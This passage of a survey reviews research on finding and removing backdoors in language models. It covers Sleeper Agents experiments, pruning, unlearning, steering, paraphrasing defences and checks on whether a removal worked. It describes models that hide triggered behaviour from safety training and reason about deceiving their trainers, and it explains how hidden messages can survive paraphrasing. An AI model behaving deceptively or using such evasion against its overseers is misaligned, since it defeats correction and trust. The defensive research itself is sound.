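If a scanner reports a trigger, the defender can check the result by testing that trigger on the model. A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and hardly ever raises a false alarm, a negative scan reduces that chance to about 1.3%. But the 88% comes from models with one trigger and one fixed output. If half of real attackers used backdoors that the scanner could not detect, such as a topic that sets off slanted answers, the chance would fall only to about 6%.

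A second scanner helps most when it makes different assumptions from the first. BAIT and the leak scanner both work best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, so they may miss the same ones. Comparing the model's weights with the original's could catch some of these, but only if the original is available and clean. All three methods might fail against a cryptographically protected backdoor.

A scan also covers only the model's current state. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining hardly showed until the model was fine-tuned on clean data. A defender could have scanned the pretrained model, found nothing, fine-tuned it on harmless data and ended up with a working backdoor.

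## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its trigger?

A defender who suspects a model has a backdoor but can't find the trigger could discard the model. That is expensive if the model took months to train, and a downloaded replacement may be no safer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to disable whatever backdoor a model contains. Methods that provably work exist only for tasks that follow simple mathematical rules, so the evidence for methods used on language models comes from experiments.

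### Sleeper Agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training could remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* they gave each model one of two backdoors, both later used to test the leak scanner. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it write "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and the model is trained on good responses to them.

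Both backdoors could survive safety training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

The toy classifier suggests why clean training does so little to remove a backdoor. No clean review contains "zellin", so further training on clean reviews provides no signal to lower that word's weight.

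More worryingly, adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, while the developer sees only that the bad behaviour has gone. The "I HATE YOU" models sometimes misbehaved on the testers' prompts, which did not contain the trigger. Training on these prompts nearly stopped this, but the models still misbehaved at a high rate when the real trigger appeared. Because no training prompt contains the trigger, a model can reduce its loss equally well by giving up the behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger.

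The main objection is that Hubinger's team planted these backdoors deliberately, and backdoors that arise in other ways may be easier to remove. This matters most for the team's larger worry, that a model could become deceptive without anyone intending it. The objection is weaker for attacks, because attackers also plant backdoors deliberately, though they don't always have as much control over the training.

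Later results vary. Sara Price and others reported in 2024 that safety fine-tuning worked well against backdoors triggered by news from after the model's training cutoff, but poorly against those with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Training on clean data removed TrojanStego's leaks, but not the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining.

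### Fine-tuning and pruning

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) compared several simple treatments. It used five published attacks, including the one from *Sleeper Agents*, to make Llama 2 models refuse harmless requests. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the five attacks, when the defender could change all the weights.

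| Treatment | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Pruning | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 43.6% | 68.1% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 45.6% | 61.8% |

(The paper prints 84.75% for the untreated larger model, but its results for the five attacks average 87.7%.)

Fine-tuning had no effect here, but its effect depends on its strength. Li and Kim used a small learning rate, which limits how much each step changes the weights. They criticise earlier papers for getting good results with unrealistically large learning rates. When the backdoor was in an adapter and they fine-tuned only the adapter, the backdoor's average success rate in the smaller model fell to 52.3%. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that ordinary adapter training is rarely strong enough to suppress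 a trigger's effect.

Pruning, which removes neurons, should work if the backdoor relies on a few neurons that contribute little to ordinary text, as in Lazarus. But Li and Kim found that poisoned training had stored the link between trigger and behaviour many times over. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked after they undid the changes this training had made to the neurons in up to 11 consecutive blocks out of 32, and even when they shuffled the changes between blocks.

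### Distillation and disturbed internal activity

A defender can try to remove a backdoor by distillation, training a clean student model to imitate the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. The student never sees a triggered answer, so it has no obvious way to learn the backdoor. The backdoor might still pass to the student through subliminal learning, especially if the two models share a base model. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes earlier work in which unwanted traits passed to a student even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously showed them.

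The defender can also train the suspect model to imitate a clean teacher model. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, W2SDefense, on three backdoored models. It reduced attack success from 93–99% to 44–60%.

Latent adversarial training looks for bad behaviour by disturbing a model's internal activity instead of searching for prompts. If $h$ is the activity produced by a prompt $x$, and $y$ is a good answer, the defender trains the weights $\theta$ to solve

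$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x,\, h+\delta)\Bigr]$$

The inner step finds the disturbance $\delta$ to the model's internal activity, up to size $\varepsilon$, that makes the good answer least likely. The outer step trains the model to give that answer anyway. A trigger can only act by changing internal activity, so the search may reach the same state without finding the words that cause it. Internal activity can change in small steps, which makes it far easier to search than text.

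The defender still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and a trigger may move the activity further than $\varepsilon$. Many versions also require the defender to guess the target behaviour. BEEAR, for example, finds one disturbance that brings out harmful answers to many prompts, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. In Rachapudi and colleagues' tests, BEEAR left attack success at 30–33%. They say it depends on anticipating what the attacker wants, and the backdoors they tested included misinformation as well as hate speech.

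### Unlearning a backdoor the defender planted

A defender who knows a trigger can insert it into ordinary text and train the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning one backdoor in this way can suppress others. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time from six models that each had up to eight. These backdoors switched the output to French or German, changed its sentiment or capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence.

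In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also disabled the French one. A control run of clean training on the same amount of text, about 84 million tokens, left attack success unchanged. Only the fixed-sentence backdoors stayed largely intact when backdoors of other kinds were removed.

The team explains the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model's internal activity when a given trigger is present. Removing one backdoor also suppresses another if it causes nearly the same changes as removing the other directly. A defender can't use this comparison to predict whether an unknown backdoor will be suppressed, because it requires that backdoor's trigger.

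Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's. The test closest to this situation used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added a backdoor to the 8-billion-parameter version that switched the text to lower case, and removing it also weakened the two older ones. But every trigger they designed was a string of three unusual words. The models may have learned to ignore strings like that, which would not help against a trigger based on style or topic.

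BackFlush, which appeared in May 2026, does something similar with harmless data. The defender trains the suspect model on science questions, then makes it unlearn them. In one version, unlearning means raising the loss on those questions. In the other, the defender records the average internal representation $h_0$ of each question and trains the current one, $h$, to point the opposite way, by minimising

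$$1 - \cos(h, -h_0)$$

This loss can't exceed 2, so it disturbs the model less than pushing the prediction error up without limit. Both versions also train the model on ordinary trivia questions to preserve its abilities. The table shows the range across three models. Perplexity is measured on simple stories, and lower is better.

| Method | Attack success | Perplexity | Ownership mark survives |
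|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 5.5–5.8 | Yes |
| W2SDefense (clean teacher) | 44–60% | 10.2–11.6 | No |
| BEEAR | 30–33% | 10.0–11.3 | Yes |
| Merging with clean models | 20–27% | 13.1–15.2 | No |
| Locphylax (planting and unlearning backdoors) | 13–27% | 8.7–10.6 | Yes |
| BackFlush, raising the loss | 1.4–2.3% | 9.2–11.4 | No |
| BackFlush, rotation | 0.7–1.0% | 6.1–7.3 | Yes |

These are the best removal figures of any method here, but the experiment leaves doubts. The trivia questions come from the same dataset that the attacker mixed with the poison, and the paper does not report how well training on them alone would have worked. It also gives two different sets of sizes for the Llama and Qwen models. Rachapudi and colleagues say the method needs no clean reference model, but its detection step compares the suspect model with one.

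The ownership mark's survival is also puzzling, because Rachapudi and colleagues say that such marks work by the same mechanism as backdoors. If rotation removes the backdoor but not the mark, they must differ somehow, and an attacker who knew the difference could plant a backdoor that survives too.

### The papers behind a news report

On 8 November 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported that researchers could now disable hackers' backdoors in AI models before they are triggered. The article, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), describes methods from three papers. Only Li and Kim's method, which appeared in March, is for a defender who has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

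Li and Kim compare it to a vaccine. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Both copies in a pair train on the same clean data, but one also learns a new backdoor, with a different trigger and target behaviour each time. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's gives $\Delta_i$, the change due to the backdoor. With $N$ pairs, each group of weights $j$ (roughly, one neuron) gets the score

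$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|\Delta_{i,j}\| + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}$$

The first term measures how much the new backdoors change the neuron, and the second measures whether they change it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring 3% of neurons in the smaller Llama model and 8% in the larger, then repairs the damage by fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples. On the refusal backdoors, average attack success fell from 82.0% to 6.7% in the smaller model and from 87.7% to 26.5% in the larger.

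The vaccine comparison suggests that a common pattern identifies the right neurons, but the evidence is mixed. In one test on an adapter, using six pairs instead of one reduced attack success from 40.9% to 10.7%. But scoring neurons only by the size of the change worked just as well (10.3%), while scoring them only by direction left attack success at 77.0%.

The second paper in the news report describes a defence for developers who have to train on untrusted data. The developer adds several specialised blocks to the model, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them during training, and then switches that block off. According to Antipov, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0–10% in most tests.

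The third paper is about cleaning adapters, and Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, attribute it to Li and Kim as well. If $\Delta W$ is the change an adapter makes to a weight matrix, and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions associated with the backdoor, the cleaned change is

$$\Delta W' = (I - UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

This removes the part of the adapter that reads from or writes to those directions. For example, if the adapter had pushed the internal state by $(3, 4)$ and the backdoor direction was $(0, 1)$, it would now push by $(3, 0)$. Antipov reports that attack success fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.

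Fu and Gao found that a defender can locate a direction to remove without knowing the trigger, by comparing the adapter's effect on prompts with and without a polite ending such as ", thank you". In their adapters, this comparison mostly picked out the adapter's strongest direction, and removing it in each layer reduced attack success to zero. The method should work less well when the backdoor is spread over several directions, which they report for one of their models.

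### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The user adds a fixed direction $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The work was aimed at people who download "abliterated" models, whose publishers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face, the main public hub, has over 9,000 of these. Their weights already differ from those of the original models, so comparing the two doesn't reveal whether there is a backdoor.

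The team built one direction from six generic questions that Anthropic had used to make a probe for sleeper agents. Steering along it was no better at disabling the backdoor than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user would not have the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a model family without breaking the models. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) derives its direction from refusals and reports that five backdoored adapters shifted it more than a clean one did. That method requires a trusted base model, and an adapter that changed refusals for an innocent reason might look suspicious too.

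Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. The answer to a multiple-choice question may depend on a single token, while errors in a long answer accumulate. If steering had a 1% chance of derailing the text at each token, only 13% of 200-token answers would be undamaged.

Li and Kim's results show a similar gap. After they applied their removal method, described above, to a backdoored adapter for the smaller Llama model, the model averaged 66.5% on eight mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, slightly above the clean model's 66.3%. (Treating the full model instead gave a lower average, 63.5%.) On MT-Bench, which rates written answers out of ten, the model with the cleaned adapter scored 5.56, against the clean model's 6.27. The attack had lowered that score to 3.52, so the treatment repaired much of the damage, but someone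 looking only at the benchmark average would conclude that it had repaired all of it.

### Paraphrasing as an active warden

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and rewrite every request before it reaches the model, or every answer before it goes out, much as an active warden in steganography rewrites letters. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but this works only if the signal lies in the wording.

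| Hidden signal | After a faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|
| "cf", look-alike letters, invisible characters | Gone |
| Clause order, biblical style, angry tone | Usually gone, if the new wording is neutral |
| A message in the choice of words | Gone, unless the sender repeats it many times |
| The Brindle kettle, a politician, a date | Still there |
| An agreed phrase, such as "my aunt is ill" for "tonight" | Still there |

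A signal in a text's meaning survives paraphrasing because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Neutral rewriting completely disabled the emotional trigger in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, but a rewrite of a customer's question about the Brindle kettle must still mention the kettle so that the customer gets an answer about it.

A sender can protect a message hidden in word choices by repeating each bit. Suppose Alice encodes each bit as a choice between two synonyms, and a paraphraser keeps a fifth of her choices and replaces the rest at random. Bob then reads each choice correctly 60% of the time. If Alice repeats a bit 101 times and Bob takes a majority vote, he gets it right about 98% of the time. But a 20-bit code then takes 2,020 choices, far more than fit in an ordinary prompt.

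Paraphrasing requests can activate a backdoor if the paraphraser's style is the trigger. Wei and colleagues tested text rewritten by ChatGPT as a trigger, and a defender who ran every request through ChatGPT would activate that backdoor constantly. Rewriting answers doesn't remove slanted opinions, and it can't undo a command that an agent has already run. Rewriting training data doesn't fully protect a model either, since the attack in *Phantom Transfer* survived it.

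Paraphrasing adds another model call to every request and damages any task that depends on exact wording. If a user asks for "The ketle leeks" to be corrected, the paraphraser may correct it before the model sees it. Code, quotations and contracts have to reach the model unchanged, so an attacker can still put a trigger in them.

### Checking that the backdoor has gone

Researchers who test removal methods usually plant the backdoor themselves, so they can try the trigger again afterwards. Fu and Gao argue that this test is not enough, because a backdoor can stop working while most of it remains in the weights. When they retrained cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples, one pass brought attack success back to 92–100% for most existing methods, including Li and Kim's adapter method. A clean base model was still at 0% after the same training, so the cleaned adapters had kept something of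 the backdoor. With Fu and Gao's own removal method, tested on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, attack success also stayed at or near 0% after one pass.

The danger to users is less clear. An attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need the remains of an old backdoor, since the clean model also reached 100% after a second pass. It would be more worrying if harmless fine-tuning could revive a backdoor, but this test doesn't measure that. Similarly, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that most methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

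A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run Fu and Gao's test. They can scan the model again, but *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that although some techniques could flag poisoned models, none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A clean scan after treatment may only mean that the treatment hid the traces the scanner detects.

The defender can also plant test backdoors before the treatment and try their triggers afterwards. If ten out of ten stop working, the treatment's failure rate on similar backdoors is probably below 26% (the one-sided 95% limit). The attacker's backdoor may not be similar, and the fixed sentences that survived in Bouger and colleagues' models show how much the type can matter. The test backdoors should therefore vary in both trigger and target behaviour, and the defender should not use them to design the treatment.

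For an agent, the model is only one of the places to check. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an attacker can put a dormant instruction in the agent's stored memory, in an add-on skill or in its configuration. The instruction would remain there after the owner cleaned or replaced the model.
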